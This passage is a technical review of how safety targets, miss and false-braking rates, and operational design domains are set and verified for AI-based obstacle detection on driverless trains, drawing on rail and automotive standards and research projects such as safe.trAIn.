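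A full calculation requires estimates of how often obstacles appear, how often people get out of the way and how severe the collisions are. Braband and colleagues judged that Germany did not have enough data to make these estimates with statistical confidence, so they used a semi-quantitative method from a German pre-standard, DIN VDE V 0831-103. The analyst assigns each failure to a class of accident, using typical events that the method's developers checked against Deutsche Bahn's accident records. The analyst then gives credit for any barriers and reads the safety requirement from a matrix. The classes are conservative because they assume an accident that is worse than average but still credible.

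The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the function. Thomas and Conrad summarise the requirements as ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, which is a hundredfold range in the tolerable failure rate.

Other researchers have sought the missing data from train drivers. In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues surveyed Serbian drivers about which obstacles matter and how they react to them. They combined the answers with accident statistics to propose criteria for safety requirements.

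The safe.trAIn project chose a different kind of target. In their final report, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *safe.trAIn*, state that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The project's safety experts therefore asked how likely the system is to fail when an obstacle is present, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand. From event trees, which branch out from an encounter to its possible outcomes, they derived a limit of 1%. They equate this probability with 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system finds:

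recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A system that finds 990 of 1,000 obstacles has a recall of 99% and just meets the target. The 1,000 obstacles must be separate encounters rather than separate images, because a network that has not learned to recognize a crouching child may miss the same child in every image.

A third figure comes from human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people get a task wrong. Braband and colleagues used it to check their matrix results against today's drivers. A German method by Hinzen gives an error probability of 2 × 10⁻³ for each piece of information a driver processes when the obstacle is clearly recognisable. They halved this to 10⁻³ because Hinzen had deliberately set his values high. High values are cautious when an analyst relies on a driver as a backup, but they make the requirement too lenient when the driver's error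 rate becomes the standard for a machine.

The British railway method RARA gives 3 to 9 errors per thousand actions for the same task. When the driver cannot tell at once whether an object is a relevant obstacle, RARA gives error probabilities of up to 1 (certain failure), and the two methods differ by up to a factor of a hundred. The figure of 10⁻³ therefore applies to a driver who already has an obvious obstacle in view, and is a poor guide to how reliably drivers recognise an unclear one, such as a dark shape in the rain.

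### Failures per hour and failures per encounter

Thomas and Conrad report a similar human error figure as 10⁻³ per hour. They attribute it to simplistic approaches and object that it would set a comparatively high target for a detector. However, the figure is demanding only as a rate per obstacle, which would require a recall of 99.9%. As an hourly rate, a detector that never found anything could meet it. If a train runs for 5,000 hours a year and meets one obstacle in that time, such a detector would fail once in 5,000 hours, or 0.2 × 10⁻³ times per hour, which is a fifth of the permitted rate.

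A rate per hour suits a function that the train relies on all the time. If train protection fails, the train may exceed its speed limit within seconds. A detector can be blind for a whole day without consequences if nobody steps onto the track, and it can be in perfect working order, with no component at fault, and still miss the one person who does. To convert between the two units, the analyst needs the encounter rate:

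dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss

The next table uses this formula to turn each target into a permitted miss probability. The two encounter rates are illustrative.

| Target | One encounter in 5,000 hours | One encounter in 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 (10⁻⁵ per hour) | 5% | 50% |
| SIL 2 (10⁻⁶ per hour) | 0.5% | 5% |
| SIL 3 (10⁻⁷ per hour) | 0.05% | 0.5% |
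| safe.trAIn (1% per encounter) | 1% | 1% |
| Human error, per encounter (10⁻³) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Human error, read as per hour (10⁻³) | No limit | No limit |

A detector that missed half the people could meet the numerical target for SIL 1 on a quiet line, but on a busier line a detector would have to find 95% of them to meet the same target.

Meller and colleagues equate their 1% with SIL 2 and note that this agrees with ATO-RISK. The table supports this only if encounters with obstacles are more than 10,000 hours apart. At one encounter in 5,000 hours, a 1% miss probability gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which falls in the SIL 1 band. SIL 2 can also refer to a separate scale in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. That scale applies to functions needed no more than once a year, and its SIL 2 band covers miss probabilities from 0.1% to just under 1%. The rail standards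 define their levels per hour, so a developer who writes "SIL 2" next to "1%" should state which scale they mean.

### A worked example

A tolerable miss probability depends on what follows from a miss. The basic calculation is

harm per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss × probability of harm after a miss

All the inputs here are illustrative. A fleet of 200 regional trains runs for 5,000 hours per train each year, one million hours in total. Each train meets a person on the track once in 5,000 hours. The detector misses 1% of them, and half of those it misses die or suffer serious injury, while the others get clear by themselves. The result is

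(1/5,000) × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

or one casualty a year across the fleet. In whole numbers, the fleet meets 200 people, misses two and hits one.

Analysts know less about the encounter rate than about any other input, because railways record collisions but seldom record the times when someone stepped off the track just before the train came. The next table varies only this rate. Its last column gives the miss probability that would hold the fleet to one casualty in ten years.

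| Hours between encounters, per train | Casualties in the fleet with a 1% miss probability | Miss probability for one casualty in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 a year | 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 1 a year | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 1 in ten years | 1% |
| 5,000,000 | 1 in a thousand years | 100% |

A tenfold error in the encounter rate causes a tenfold error in the permitted miss probability, which is a whole SIL. In the last row the train needs no detector, which is roughly the argument for running metros and desert ore trains without one. The stricter targets are also much harder to demonstrate because they require more test encounters.

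The legal treatment of trespassers also affects the encounter rate. If nine in ten people on the line were trespassers or suicidal, and the analyst left them out, the encounter rate would fall to a tenth and the permitted miss probability would rise tenfold. A detector built to that limit would also miss ten times as many of the children.

The formula also doesn't account for when the detector finds a person, and a detection is of little use if the train can no longer stop. In the example, the detector finds 198 of the 200 people. If it found 30% of them too late to prevent harm, there would be about 59 further casualties, compared with one from the misses. A recall target therefore needs to specify a detection distance, and a detection inside the stopping distance should count as a miss.

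### How many collisions drivers avoid

By the same rule, drivers miss most obstacles. Lahneche and colleagues used accident records from a large European railway operator to try to calculate how many collisions drivers avoid. The records list all 921 accidents in one region since January 2022, of which 611 had a usable location.

Lahneche and colleagues also lacked a figure for how often trains encounter obstacles, so they estimated it from accidents in poor visibility. At night the headlights reach only 100 to 150 m, and in a curve the driver's view is blocked. They assume that a driver can never brake in time under these conditions, so every obstacle leads to a recorded accident and the accident rate equals the rate at which obstacles appear. They also assume that obstacles are equally common in good and poor visibility, and that accidents happen only when there is an obstacle and the driver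 reacts too late. Under these assumptions, if the accident rate is lower on straight track by day, the difference is due to drivers reacting in time.

They estimated that 39.23% of the network was curved and that 31.63% of train traffic ran at night. Good visibility, meaning straight track by day, therefore accounted for 41.55% of all running. If drivers made no difference, 41.55% of the accidents should have happened there too. The actual share was 33.72%. The proportion of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then

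1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 28.43%

with a 95% confidence interval from 15.70% to 39.80%. Over all conditions, drivers avoid 11.81%, since the method allows them no success at night or in curves.

The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the accident sample, and the assumptions affect the estimate more. If obstacles were 50% more common on straight track by day than elsewhere, which is plausible for children at play, the same data would imply that drivers avoid 52% of collisions there. If obstacles were 20% less common there, as may be true of deer, the figure would fall to about 11%. The accident categories include wild animals, fallen trees and thrown stones as well as people, so the 28% does not describe people alone.

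The assumption about curves is also too strict. Lahneche and colleagues set the threshold for a curve at a radius of 10 km. With 5 m of free space beside the line of sight, a driver can see more than 600 m ahead in such a curve, and they acknowledge that not all curves impair the view equally. Sounding the horn can also get a person off the track at night when the brakes cannot help. Any success in the "impossible" conditions would mean that there were more obstacles than the method counted, and that drivers avoided more of them. If drivers avoided 20% of collisions in poor visibility, the figure for good visibility would rise to 43%. Four of the six researchers also work for Futurail, a company that develops driverless train technology and would benefit from a low benchmark. Even so, no reasonable adjustment would raise the share of collisions that drivers prevent to 99%.

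The error rate of 10⁻³ is compatible with the 72% of collisions that drivers fail to avoid in daylight, because drivers nearly always react to an obstacle they can plainly see but often see it too late. Tagiew and Balaji collect measurements of the distance at which drivers detect obstacles. In Russian field tests, drivers detected an adult at 323 m on average and a child at 186 m. With the brake values from the earlier stopping-distance example, a train could stop in time for the adult from about 70 km/h and for the child from just over 50 km/h. In Japanese accident statistics, the median distance was 60 m for a fallen tree and 30 m for a fallen rock.

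### Whether "as good as a driver" is enough

Zeller gives the safety target of safe.trAIn as "overall as good as driver". This target has a strong legal basis because the regulation provides for this kind of comparison. It is also sensible, because society accepts the railway's current level of safety, and a stricter rule could exclude a detector that would save more people than the drivers it replaces.

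A detector can outperform drivers overall and still do worse in some conditions. Suppose that in 100 encounters by day and 100 at night, drivers avoid 28 collisions by day and none at night. A detector with thermal cameras that avoided 10 by day and 40 at night would avoid 50 in total, 22 more than the drivers. But trains using it would hit 18 more people by day, and those people's families would be unlikely to accept the better average as a justification. Comparing results by condition and by type of person would reveal this loss, but would require far more data on drivers than anyone has.

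A driver's lapse does not carry over to the next train, but all 200 trains in a fleet would run the same network weights. If the network fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair, every train has that defect until someone notices and corrects it.

The driver's performance is also a weak standard in the conditions where a detector could help most. At night on a fast line, a detector could match drivers while detecting almost nothing. It makes more sense to treat the driver's performance as a minimum in each set of conditions, and to require more wherever the sensors can deliver it.

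The public may ask for more than the legal minimum. German operating rules require the driver to prevent harm to the train, and Zeller presents detecting heavy obstacles as a continuation of that duty. But he describes detecting people on the track as "probably needed for public acceptance", which implies that the existing rules alone might not require it. *Acceptance conditions for automated rail transport* describes a project by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to find out what passengers, operators and other groups expect of GoA3 and GoA4 trains. Their answers could raise the target above the legal minimum, but they will not provide an encounter rate or a miss probability.

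Assessors also need a written description of the driver's performance in a form they can use. A temporary working group in Germany set out to provide this in DIN SPEC 91516, which covers human performance in the driving task as a basis for specifying AI for automatic trains. A DIN SPEC requires less consensus than a full standard and is quicker to produce. Thomas and Conrad hope DIN SPEC 91516 will help revise the use of drivers as a reference, and Tagiew and Balaji want it to become a full standard.

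Tagiew and Balaji report new data from two simulator studies with 43 qualified drivers. Cubes 90 or 180 cm wide, in the orange of a German safety jacket or a duller brown, appeared about 800 m ahead of the simulated train as it travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. The drivers had to sound the horn when they saw one. The 711 measurements give reaction times and distances, which standards writers could use to set requirements for a detector.

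They do not yet give a miss probability, because the cleaned data omit the number of cubes that drivers failed to notice. The drivers also knew that cubes were coming, and on one route they met eight in about 35 minutes. A regional driver who meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year is unlikely to be as alert. Tagiew and Balaji rank accident records as more realistic than simulators, and both as more realistic than theoretical human reliability analysis, which produced the 10⁻³ figure.

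### The price of braking for nothing

A developer can meet almost any limit on miss probability by making the train brake more readily. Thomas and Conrad therefore list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals, alongside detecting people and dangerous objects. Gleirscher and colleagues, by contrast, do not count a false alarm as a hazard for their freight train, which carries no passengers who could fall when it brakes.

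Braking for a false detection poses different dangers on a railway than on a road. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) gives the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle that is not there and is hit by the vehicle behind. Railway signalling keeps the following train at a distance, so on a passenger train the harm is mostly to people inside, who may be standing, carrying luggage or walking to the toilet. A long halt adds another risk if impatient passengers open the doors and climb down onto the line.

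To include this harm in the worked example, suppose, again only for illustration, that one false emergency stop in a thousand seriously injures a passenger. A train that makes one false stop every 1,000 hours then causes 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, as many as the detector's misses. At one false stop every 28 hours, the rate calculated earlier, false stops would injure about 36 times as many people as misses.

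If the developer lowers the confidence threshold and halves the miss probability from 1% to 0.5%, the change prevents 5 × 10⁻⁷ casualties per hour. It is worthwhile only if it adds less than one false stop in 2,000 hours, which at ten images a second is one extra false alarm in 72 million images. A train that brakes for every shadow could meet a 1% target for missed obstacles, so the target also needs a limit on false stops.

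## Defining the operating conditions

A limit such as 1% missed obstacles means little without the conditions it applies to. A detector that meets it on straight track at noon may miss most people in a snowstorm. Developers therefore define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system may operate. The idea comes from the car industry. Meller and colleagues quote a definition for rail that includes everything relevant to the AI system, so an ODD also lists things that must be absent.

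Some AI systems have a very short ODD. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Its ODD sets a range of brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and displacement of up to 5 mm. A factory can enforce these limits, but a railway has little control over what appears in front of its trains.

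### What the domain of a train contains

*A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adapts the car industry's standard, ISO 34503, to German railways. It keeps the standard's three main groups and adds a fourth for tasks other than driving.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Type of line, curves, gradients, switches, signals, platforms, level crossings, tunnels, bridges, vegetation |
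| Environmental conditions | Rain, snow, hail, temperature, dust, light, radio and positioning |
| Dynamic elements | The train's own speed, people, animals, road vehicles, other trains, parked wagons |
| Operational conditions | Shunting, passengers boarding, communication with the control centre |

Some operating conditions matter only to a machine. For example, railways paint some rails white to keep them cooler in hot weather. A driver would hardly notice, but the paint could cause errors in a network that has only learned to follow brown rails.

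Many attributes are divided into numerical classes. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. Rain has five classes, from under 2.5 mm an hour to over 100 mm an hour. Snow is light if visibility exceeds 1 km and heavy if it is below 500 m. The snow classes come from the car standard and suit trains poorly. With the brake values used earlier, a train at 160 km/h needs 1,500 m to stop, so even in snow classed as light it might not be able to stop within the visible distance.

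ISO 34503 distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is everything the vehicle may meet on its route. The ODD is specific to one system and may be smaller. If a line has fog on 20 days a year and the ODD excludes fog, the operator needs another way to run trains on those days.

*Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) objects to the usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD), which refers to the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". Rolling stock combines many existing designs, so nobody designed the whole train for one set of conditions. The paper proposes a model of the operational domain instead.

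### How safe.trAIn built its domain

Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) developed a method for the safe.trAIn project for defining an operational design domain (ODD) and maintaining it during development (*Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*). They also collected evidence that the ODD is sufficiently complete and consistent, and tried the method on a fully automated train. An ODD is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to safety, and consistent if its parts do not contradict each other or the requirements and data built on them.

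The ODD comes early because so much depends on it. In the process described by Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, engineers specify it during the first stage, together with the use cases. An entry such as "level crossing without barriers, at night" then passes through the following steps:

1. Safety engineers include it in the hazard analysis and ask what could happen if the detector misses someone there.
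2. System engineers write a requirement, for instance a distance at which the train must detect a pedestrian on the crossing.
3. The data team collects and labels night images of such crossings for training, and separate ones for testing.
4. Testers run the scenario in simulation, then with the real hardware, and finally on a track.
5. The safety case claims safety for this condition and cites the results.
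6. In service, the operator records conditions that the ODD does not contain, and the developers use them in the next version.

If the engineers forget to list an operating condition in the first stage, every later step can still succeed without anyone noticing the gap, because the tests would cover 100% of an incomplete list.

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) explains how the project used the method. It lists an inadequately specified ODD first among its AI safety concerns and counts the concern as mitigated because Weiß and colleagues supplied several kinds of evidence from a defined process. Such evidence can show that competent people searched systematically for relevant conditions, but it cannot prove that they found them all. The assessor must therefore judge whether the ODD's completeness is "sufficient".

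Software is more useful for checking consistency. Fraunhofer IKS's *Railway AI Systems* describes a tool that stores an ODD in machine-readable form and compares it with the customer's expectations and the labels in a data set. If the ODD includes wheelchairs but the annotators labelled everyone as "person", the tool can show the mismatch. If neither the ODD nor the labels mention wheelchairs, there is no mismatch between them to show.

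Fraunhofer's taxonomy and procedure became the basis of DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004, 2025). DIN's working group included people from Deutsche Bahn, Siemens and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. The document covers the ODD's life cycle, from the operational concept and risk analysis to data balancing, testing and monitoring in service, and includes obstacle detection as one of three worked applications. But its scope excludes ODD requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area, as well as the ODDs of individual routes and how to assess them. A developer can use the document's vocabulary but still has to persuade an assessor that the ODD for a particular line is good enough.

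### Splitting the domain into cells

A requirement that covers a whole ODD, such as "detect people by day and night in all weather", is too broad to test directly. In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) split the range of possible inputs into small areas called micro-ODDs. They break the acceptable risk down into performance targets for each learned component, then verify these targets in each micro-ODD. They consider full test coverage infeasible, so they test higher-risk areas more.

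The term "micro-ODD" is slightly older. *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness While Ensuring the Safety* (Koopman, 2021), a patent application for road vehicles, gives each micro-ODD its own safety limits. For a train, this could mean running more slowly in fog instead of not running at all.

Thomas and Conrad argue that micro-ODDs partly close the gap between a requirement and a trained network. Each cell can have its own explicit requirement, such as "detect a child beside a platform, at dusk, in light rain, at 200 m". A reviewer can check whether the training data contain this case, and a tester can measure how well the detector handles it. Structural coverage remains unsolved, and tracing the requirement to particular weights would take further analysis of the network.

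Multiplying together the number of classes for each attribute gives the number of cells. The weather, temperature and light classes come from Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, and the others are illustrative. The last two columns show a narrower ODD, limited to daylight and speeds up to 40 km/h, with no snow and at most light rain.

| Attribute | Classes, broad ODD | Cells so far | Classes, narrow ODD | Cells so far |
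|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (day, twilight, night) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain (none, five intensities) | 6 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Snow (none, three intensities) | 4 | 72 | 1 | 2 |
| Temperature | 5 | 360 | 3 | 6 |
| Place (open track, station, level crossing, tunnel, bridge) | 5 | 1,800 | 2 | 12 |
| Track (straight, curved) | 2 | 3,600 | 2 | 24 |
| Speed band | 4 | 14,400 | 1 | 24 |
| Object (adult, child, wheelchair user, animal, road vehicle, fallen tree) | 6 | 86,400 | 6 | 144 |

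Some cells are impossible, such as a cloudburst below −10 °C. But even if nine in ten cells in the broad ODD were impossible, 8,640 would remain, and the table omits clothing, posture, distance and dirt on the lens.

About 300 separate encounters without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Repeating this in every cell would take 26 million encounters for the broad ODD and 43,200 for the narrow one. The second figure is still large, but a test team could plan for it with staged encounters and simulation.

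Testing only the common cells is risky, because the overall result is a weighted sum:

overall miss probability = sum over all cells of (share of encounters × miss probability in the cell)

Suppose that a detector misses 0.5% of obstacles in ordinary conditions and 30% on snowy nights, and that 2% of encounters happen on snowy nights. Its overall miss rate is 0.49% + 0.6% = 1.09%, so it fails the 1% target, and more than half of its misses come from a rare condition. A detector can also meet the overall target while failing completely in a very rare cell. If one encounter in a thousand involved a wheelchair user, missing all of them would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Each cell therefore also needs its own limit.

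### A small domain in practice

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* shows how far a developer can narrow an operational design domain (ODD). A simulated shunting locomotive in Munich drives on sight from one track to another, in sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The researchers split this journey into four micro-ODDs at the points where the track layout changes. They used cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 m as obstacles, rather than listing rabbits, branches and people, because this locomotive only has to detect whether something is in the way. Eight variations of the scenarios, each tested without a cube and with six sizes of cube, gave 56 test runs.

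Even within this ODD, the system behaved unexpectedly in several ways. The software reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 m but failed to group the laser points of larger ones into an object, so it could miss an obstacle the size of a wagon. It also stopped the locomotive for cubes beside the track, because its digital map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points. Evenly spaced points would be about 58 m apart, and the map would be wrong by up to 2 m on a curve with a radius of 200 m. In the fourth scenario, which had no obstacle, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

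With so few conditions, the researchers could find the cause of each fault. Using cubes also removes the need to list every possible object, but cubes suit a laser check of the clearance gauge better than a trained network, because a network that detects an orange cube may still miss a child.

### How narrowing the domain helps approval

A narrower ODD has fewer cells and can also make each cell easier. Limiting the speed to 40 km/h, for example, brings the stopping distance within the range of ordinary lidar. Excluding level crossings removes a group of hazards from the analysis. The French authority's idea of approving a stated accuracy under stated conditions also depends on limits like these.

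An operator can choose the route, speed and hours of service but not who climbs onto the track, so the table keeps all six object classes. Excluding children from the ODD would make the tests easier without making the train safer.

A narrow ODD also limits the benefits. A train that may run without a driver only by day in good weather still needs one on winter evenings. The operator can extend the ODD later, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom warn that changing an ODD after retraining is slow and expensive. They hope that standardised ODDs will reduce the cost.

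### Which trains could be certified

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska examined which driverless trains could be approved with current technology. They designed a train controller on paper and evaluated it against ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose examples come mainly from road vehicles. They concluded that freight trains, metros and trams with this design could be certified, but high-speed passenger trains could not.

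Their ODD has four parts, one for each mode of operation. In normal operation the train drives itself, by day or night and in any weather. In degraded operation it still drives itself but more slowly, for instance because its position is uncertain. If an essential function fails permanently, a person takes over by remote control or, where that is impossible, someone boards the train to drive it. Ordinary software switches between these modes according to fixed rules, so developers can approve that part under the existing rail standards.

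Those who set the speed limit relied on a single source, *A Review of Vision-Based On-Board Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation in Railways* (2021). They concluded from it that experimental evidence for obstacle detection existed only up to 120 km/h, and they knew of no technology that worked reliably for high-speed trains.

The positive verdict also depends on several assumptions:

- Interlocking continues to keep trains apart, so the detector does not have to do that job.
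- Each perception function has two channels, one conventional and one learned, which fail independently and contain no systematic errors.
- The training and test data cover the ODD without bias, and the network does not keep learning in service.
- The remaining risk is acceptable. Full conformity with ANSI/UL 4600 requires a calculation of this risk, which they left out.

The second assumption is especially demanding because gaps in the training data produce systematic errors. Haxthausen and colleagues themselves consider a train that relies only on learned perception uncertifiable. Their result also concerns an American standard, so a European authority would not have to accept it.

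Even at 120 km/h, a train may be unable to stop in time. With the brake values used earlier, it needs about 860 m. The type of freight train in the 2021 review needs 700 m to stop from 80 km/h, so at the same deceleration it would need nearly 1,600 m from 120 km/h. Freight trains are on the list of certifiable trains although they brake worst. An ordinary regional passenger train at 100 km/h is neither on that list nor among the trains ruled out.

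Later sensing work gives little reason to raise the 120 km/h limit. The long-range laser of Hajj Assaf and colleagues needs another system to find the person first, and the camera system of Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues estimates distance poorly beyond 200 m. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon are stricter than Haxthausen and colleagues, and consider on-board perception applicable only to trains driving on sight and to special cases such as entering a station, because braking distances are long. The limit therefore looks optimistic for stopping in front of a person. A detector could still be useful at higher speeds for sounding the horn or reducing the force of a collision.

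### Conditions nobody listed

The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises developers to compare their ODD with published lists of conditions, but no such list guarantees completeness. A more detailed ODD describes the conditions more precisely but can become too large to handle. York suggests starting with broad categories that cover everything and then refining them one by one. An unforeseen object then at least falls under "other object on the track", although this does not provide any training images of it.

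Lists also go out of date. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon include e-scooters among the objects that may end up on a track, which few people would have thought of in 2010. Haxthausen and colleagues point out that a ban on effective weedkillers or a new noise barrier can change how a line's surroundings look. The taxonomy also lists rain, low sun and wet rails separately, so it can miss a case where a detector fails only when all three occur together. Safety engineers use the term "triggering condition" for a condition that makes a fault-free system fail.

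*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes another approach, deriving the ODD from recorded data. The resulting boundaries are explicit, repeatable and independent of an expert's memory. But the data contain only what happened during recording, so an ODD derived from the 88 minutes of data from Diotallevi and colleagues would leave out any conditions that did not occur in that time.

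Zeller and Schnitzer report that the safe.trAIn project could not demonstrate reliable behaviour in corner cases, partly because it lacked a method for identifying the corner cases of a given operational design domain (ODD). They also cite a study of pedestrian detection for cars in which even a very restricted ODD led to a huge safety argument, and it remained unclear whether that argument was complete.

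A driverless train that fails to detect an obstacle may also fail to detect the collision, which a driver would usually hear or feel. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Impact and Overrun Detection in Automated Rail Transport* (2025) therefore calls for additional equipment to detect collisions on open lines. This equipment would also help developers discover conditions missing from the operational design domain (ODD), though only after an accident.

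### Recognising the edge of the domain

An ODD protects people only if the train stays inside it. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, which deals with road vehicles, makes staying inside the ODD a condition for a complete safety case. Some attributes are simple to check, since the train's systems already have its speed, the time and, from a map, whether a level crossing is ahead. Rain and fog have to be measured. Unfamiliar kinds of object are the hardest to check for, because the detector would have to identify them as unfamiliar.

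Developers hope to solve the last problem with out-of-distribution detection, a run-time check for inputs unlike the training data. Fraunhofer IKS developed one such method in safe.trAIn, but Zeller and Schnitzer still list reliable out-of-distribution detection among the project's open problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a more basic difficulty, which is that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions, so they have no exact boundary to monitor.

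Even a perfect monitor may react too late. Suppose a train at 120 km/h enters a fog bank where it can detect a person only 200 m ahead. It must slow to about 55 km/h to be able to stop within that distance. With the same brake values as before, slowing to that speed takes 28 seconds and about 700 m, and until then the train cannot stop within 200 m. The operator therefore needs a warning before the train reaches the fog, for example from weather stations or from the train in front.

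### Stopping a train and stopping a car

A car that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) can often pull over and wait, but a train can stop only on its own track, possibly in a tunnel or on a bridge. There it blocks the line, so the train behind must stop too, and any passengers who climb down onto the track become obstacles that other trains have to detect.

Haxthausen and colleagues prescribe an emergency stop followed by degraded operation when obstacle detection fails. Once the train has switched to remote or manual control, someone must reset the controller before the train can drive itself again. This works for a single defective train, but fog could push every train in a region out of its operational design domain within the same half hour. If 30 trains need remote control, the operator needs 30 remote drivers or has to leave passengers waiting.

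Slow running is often a better fallback than standing still. At 40 km/h the train needs only 110 m to stop, and it can usually continue to the next station, where passengers can get off safely. But the developer then has to treat slow running in fog as part of the ODD, with its own requirements, training data and tests.

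## Hazards that arise without any fault

A train can also fail to detect someone well inside its operational design domain (ODD), even when every part of the detector is working. Suppose a regional train is running at 80 km/h at dusk, and a man in dark clothes is walking along the track in front of a dark hedge. The camera delivers a sharp image and the computer runs the network as trained, but the network outputs a box around the man with a confidence of 0.3. The threshold is 0.5, so the software discards the box. The score passes the threshold only when the train is 150 m away. With the brake values used earlier, the train needs 400 m to stop, so it hits him at about 67 km/h.

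### Why a search for faults finds nothing

Classical functional safety, the discipline behind the safety integrity levels (SILs), deals with hazards that begin with a fault. The fault may be random, like a broken solder joint, or systematic, like a programming mistake. It causes an error inside the system, the error causes a failure, and the failure creates the hazard. Engineers work out how each part could fail, then add self-tests, spare channels or stricter development rules. For a camera, they would consider a black image, a frozen image and a loose cable. This analysis would not identify the case of the man in dark clothes, where nothing has failed. Zeller (2023), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, therefore considers it necessary to analyse the weaknesses of a machine-learning system's algorithms as well as the system's failures.

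These weaknesses can easily cause more missed detections than faults do. Suppose that the hardware and the hand-written software just meet the SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. In the earlier worked example, a train meets a person once in 5,000 hours and the detector misses 1% of them, or one person in 500,000 hours. Even if every dangerous failure occurred when a person was on the track, there would be twenty misses without a fault for every miss caused by one, and a classical fault tree would include only the misses caused by faults.

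Repeated attempts don't help much either. A detector that processes ten images a second has 45 chances to find the man while the train goes from 500 m to 400 m away from him. But his clothes are equally dark in every image, so a detector that misses him in one will probably miss him in the others. If each image had an independent 50% chance of a miss, the chance of missing him in all 45 would be only about 3 in 100 trillion.

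The miss could still be called a fault. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), on AI in driving automation, describes ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, as dealing with deviations from specified behaviour. A detector that must "detect every person" deviates when it misses one. Zeller and Schnitzer likewise describe AI as a new source of systematic failures. But whether the miss can be remedied matters more than what it is called. A programmer can correct a mistake found in the code, but no camera network will find every person in every light. Some misses will remain after the best possible development, and someone has to decide which of them are acceptable. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE*, ISO 26262 does not yet sufficiently cover such weaknesses of AI components. In rail, CENELEC limits EN 50129 to functional safety.

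### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The standard excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and cyberattacks. It is also not meant for functions such as airbags, which engineers already have trusted methods of checking.

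A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. The requirement "detect a standing adult at 400 m" is insufficiently specified because it leaves out a man sitting on the rail, and the developers may never have trained the network to find him. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit. For example, a network may often miss people at dusk even though it is supposed to find them. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of an object detector whose detection rate is too low.

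An insufficiency does harm only under certain circumstances, called the triggering condition, which is often a combination. The detector might find a man in dark clothes at noon and a track worker in an orange jacket at dusk, but miss a man when dark clothes, dusk and a hedge together push the score below the threshold. The wrong output then leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, in this case a train that does not brake. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 places the hazard in the vehicle's behaviour.

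ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves dangerously in them. The examples here are for a train.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a worker in an orange jacket at noon, whom the detector finds in every test | Area 2: a man in dark clothes at dusk, whom it found too late in a test |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a person in a carnival costume, whom nobody thought of but whom it would find | Area 3: a situation nobody thought of, in which it would miss someone |

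*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the aim is to improve the specification and design so that there are fewer hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Developers can work on a known hazardous scenario directly, but they must first discover an unknown one. Discovery moves the scenario from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), so a growing list of known problems can be a sign of progress. Nobody can count the scenarios left in area 3, and developers can only estimate the risk from how often long testing still turns up new ones.

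### The man in dark clothes, step by step

No rail project has to follow ISO 21448, but its procedure works for the example. The figures are again illustrative.

The developers first describe the function and its known limits. The train runs at up to 80 km/h by day and at dusk, and the detector must find an adult 400 m away.

Next they identify the hazard, which is that the train continues towards a person without braking in time, and set a criterion for the risk that may remain. They might use the 1% limit from safe.trAIn and apply it separately to encounters at dusk, so that good results at noon cannot offset bad ones at dusk.

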